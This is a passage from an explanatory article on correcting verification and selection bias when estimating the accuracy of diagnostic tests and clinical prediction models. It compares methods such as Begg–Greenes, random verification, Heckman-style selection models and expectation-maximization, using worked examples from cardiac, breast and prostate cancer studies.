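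The correction assumes that verification depends only on the test result, so that people with a negative result are equally likely to be ill whether or not they had the definitive test. Extended versions also let verification depend on recorded facts such as age, but neither the original nor the extended versions are right if doctors ordered the definitive test because a patient looked unwell. If ill people with a negative result were twice as likely to be verified as healthy people with the same result, the 800 would include about 21 ill people instead of 40, and the sensitivity would be 88%. If they were half as likely, the sensitivity would be 66%. Xiao-Hua Zhou extended the method so that an analyst who supplies a range of such ratios gets a range of accuracies.

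Arifin and Yusof's *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2022) shows how much the assumption can matter in real data. Of 2,688 patients who had a SPECT scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the heart, 471 later had an angiogram, the definitive test for narrowed heart arteries.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
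| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Model in which verification can depend on the disease | 71.2% | 64.4% |

By either correction, the uncorrected figures are badly wrong, but the corrected sensitivities differ by more than ten points. It is impossible to tell from the records which is right, because nobody knows how many of the 2,217 other patients had narrowed arteries.

The corrected estimate also depends heavily on the few ill people with a negative result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people, 40 of whom had a biopsy despite a normal scan. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 biopsies find cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom were verified, for a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. The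 corrected AUROC was right on average, but in individual studies it mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study that verified all of its 100 participants would have been about as precise.

One of Cronin and Vickers's examples concerns PSA testing for prostate cancer. A screening study had reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60, apparently without finding any cancer among those with the lowest PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one cancer in that group would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.78. Results from a different trial, which had biopsied men whatever their PSA, suggested that the group contained well over 100 cancers.

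Researchers who plan the verification can make the Begg–Greenes assumption true. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, verify everyone with a positive result and a random sample of those with a negative one. Because the sample is random, verification among people with a negative result can't depend on how ill they looked. If m of the N people with a negative result are in the sample and c of those m are ill, the estimated number of missed cases is c × N / m. The method also gives a confidence interval and a way to choose m in advance so that the interval is narrow enough.

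Tang and colleagues tested the method on an algorithm that searches hospital records for breast cancer that has come back. Clinical reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the true accuracy was known. Of 1,649 patients with a known outcome at five years, about 190 had a positive result, and the method needed only their charts and 175 from the rest. Over 500 repetitions with different random samples, the average estimate of sensitivity was 69.4%, close to the true 67.9%. Most single-sample estimates fell between 56% and 85%, so a hospital that used the method once could still get an estimate far from the true value. Directing more of the reviews to patients with higher risk scores did not consistently reduce the error.

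The guarantee covers only the people on the hospital's list. It also depends on reviewers reading every chart in the sample. In simulations, the results became biased when ill patients were slightly more likely than others to have their charts reviewed. A chart shows a cancer only if a doctor found it and wrote it down. To check a model on people with no recorded cancer, researchers would have to scan the people in the random sample.

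### Modelling the decision to test

If doctors act on things they don't record, an analyst can try to infer those things from the decision itself. The economist James Heckman developed this approach in the 1970s for problems such as wages, which are known only for people who have jobs. Applied to medicine, it uses two equations:

a patient is tested if x·b + u > 0

test outcome = x·c + z

Here x·b and x·c are weighted sums of the recorded facts, u stands for everything unrecorded that affects the decision to test, and z stands for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome. If doctors are good at noticing illness, u and z tend to be high in the same patients. Someone who was tested although their record implied only a 5% chance of it must have had a high u. If u follows a bell curve, it averages about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in such patients, compared with 0.1 in tested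 patients whose chance was 95%. The analyst can estimate how much the outcome rises with u and remove that effect when predicting for untested people.

Without further information, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Economists therefore look for a variable that affects testing but not the disease, such as the difference between emergency shifts that Mullainathan and Obermeyer used. Most archives don't record such a variable.

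Balachandar and colleagues use medical knowledge instead. In their model, a patient's risk score is r = x·c + z, the chance of disease rises with r, and the chance of a test rises with r + x·d. The term x·d measures how far doctors depart from testing by risk alone. They then add two constraints:

- The prevalence constraint fixes how common the disease is among everyone, tested or not. They set it at 2% from national breast cancer statistics. Since 51% of the women had a mammogram and 3% of those had cancer, this implies that about 1% of the others had it.
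- The expertise constraint sets d to zero for at least one recorded fact, which can then affect testing only through risk. The team applied it to facts such as height, but not to age, race, deprivation or genetic risk, because screening rules and unequal access could affect testing through these.

Heckman's model is a special case of this one. With the prevalence constraint, the estimated risk no longer fell with age. Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among women who had no mammogram during the study but came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the highest fifth and 1.6% of the lowest reported a later diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, slightly above the 0.60 of a model that counted every untested woman as healthy. The simpler model separated the highest and lowest fifths of the untested women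 equally well.

Better evidence that the model had inferred real differences in risk came from family history, which the researchers had withheld from it. Of the women with the highest estimated unrecorded risk, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest. The model also estimated that women with high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, probably because their doctors didn't know their genetic results.

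The results depend on the constraints being roughly right. They hardly changed when the researchers raised or lowered the assumed cancer rate among untested women by half, but assuming a rate of zero would distort the model's estimates. UK Biobank volunteers have less cancer than the general population, so the national rate may be too high for them. The women who came back for a later visit were also a selected group. The model used only seven facts about each woman. Balachandar and colleagues expect the approach to extend to images, but their fitting method would probably be too slow for data with so many variables.

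### Estimating the missing labels

Chang and Wiens correct for disparate censorship with expectation-maximization, a general procedure that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the disease from tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, from the patient's features and group, and then leave it unchanged.
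3. Label each tested patient with the real result, and each untested patient with the first model's current estimate of their risk, such as 0.4.
4. Retrain the first model on all the patients with these labels, adding a penalty if it predicts more recorded cases than the dataset has.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The penalty in step 4 uses the predicted risk multiplied by the chance of testing, which gives the chance that a patient would appear in the records as ill. For an untested patient with a current estimate of 40%, the target in one round of retraining would be about 30% if such patients are tested 90% of the time, but 39% if they are tested 10% of the time. The estimates fall less where testing is rare, which counteracts the original labels' tendency to make undertested groups look healthy.

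In the simulation described earlier, the method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for counting untested people as healthy and 0.815 for training on tested patients alone. However, it was more consistent than training on tested patients alone across the simulation's many rules for who was ill, with an AUROC of 0.768 in the worst case, compared with 0.623. The worst-case performance gap between the two groups of patients was also smaller. With the sepsis records, the method's median AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 with all the true labels.

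When most people were tested, training on tested patients alone was good enough, and when very few were, every method left large differences between the groups. Chang and Wiens assume that x includes everything that affects both testing and the disease, so unlike Balachandar's model, theirs does not account for a doctor's unrecorded impression. Under that assumption, tested patients alone would give the right answer if the data were plentiful, so the method can help only by making better use of limited data. The researchers hid the sepsis labels themselves, so it is unknown how the method performs when real doctors decide whom to test.

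Selection is also harder to correct in an imaging model when the images themselves are missing. If someone had an electrocardiogram but never an echocardiogram, a hospital can estimate a label for the electrocardiogram. But a person who never had a chest X-ray has no image to label. Statistical methods can estimate how common a disease is among such people or reweight the images of similar patients, but they can't supply the missing images.

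### Testing more people

The most direct remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of the people whom doctors didn't refer for it. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 50,000 people who have never had an echocardiogram. The model flags 5,000, and the hospital scans all of them and finds heart disease in 2,000. It then scans 1,000 people picked at random from the other 45,000 and finds heart disease in 20. This suggests that the model missed about 900 cases and has a sensitivity of 69%, or roughly 59% to 77% allowing for chance. EchoNext's silent deployment did not include such a random sample.

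Scanning all 1,000 people means doing 980 ultrasounds that turn out normal. That may be acceptable for a harmless test, if the clinic has the capacity. Cronin and Vickers point out that random biopsies or heart catheterizations are much harder to justify, because healthy people would face discomfort and possible complications for no benefit. Researchers can instead follow people for several years, but this misses diseases that cause no symptoms in that time. People can also refuse to take part. If 400 of the 1,000 do, the sample again depends on who chose to come, and people with symptoms may be more likely to attend.

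Consecutive enrolment means including every eligible patient in order of arrival, so that researchers can't pick the clear cases. It costs little more than ordinary recruitment and raises few ethical problems if the patients would have had the test anyway. How much selection bias it removes depends on where enrolment starts. If researchers enrol every patient who arrives for a chest CT, they no longer choose the patients, but the sample still depends on whom doctors refer. Enrolling and scanning every patient who visits a GP with a cough removes the effect of referral too, but it costs much more, exposes many people to radiation they may not need, and still leaves out people who never saw a GP.

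A prospective trial can go further by inviting people whom doctors had not referred, as DISCOVERY did, or by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the model. Random assignment balances unrecorded differences between the groups on average, so the trial can show whether using the model leads to more diagnoses or fewer deaths even if many patients never have the definitive test. The missing tests may still leave the model's sensitivity unknown. Such trials often need thousands of patients and years of follow-up, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Consent is usually easier to obtain than for random biopsies, because doctors still decide who needs a test.

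Sometimes it is too late to run the missing test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses experts' judgements of how patients might have recovered after cardiac arrest if treatment decisions had not hidden the outcome. These judgements add information that the records lack, but they are opinions, and the experts may share the beliefs behind the original decisions.

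Even a small random sample can make an old archive more useful. If a weighted archive suggests that 6% of the target population has a disease, and a random sample of 1,000 people finds it in 2%, the weights probably don't account for something that doctors noticed when referring patients. The sample also provides the prevalence that a model like Balachandar's needs. Paying to scan 1,000 randomly chosen people may therefore be better value than adding 100,000 more images of referred patients, at least for estimating risk.

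| Method | What must be known | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Each person's chance of being in the dataset, and every reason for it that is linked to the disease | Missing images of people who are never scanned; unrecorded reasons for a scan |
| Worst-case limit on error | Some causes of selection in full, averages for the others | The model itself; causes missing from the dataset |
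| Begg–Greenes | The first test's result for everyone, and that verification depended only on it | Verification based on symptoms; estimates that rest on a few missed cases |
| Random verification of negative results | A full list of the people studied | Bias in who got onto the list |
| Model of the testing decision | How common the disease is, and a fact that affects testing only through risk | A badly wrong prevalence; missing images |
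| Expectation-maximization | Everything that affects both testing and disease | Doctors' unrecorded impressions; groups that are never tested |
| Random sample of unreferred people | Whom the model is meant for | Refusals; diseases too rare for the sample |
| Consecutive enrolment | The point in care at which to start | Selection before that point |
| Randomised trial | Which outcome matters to patients | Unknown sensitivity, if few people have the definitive test |
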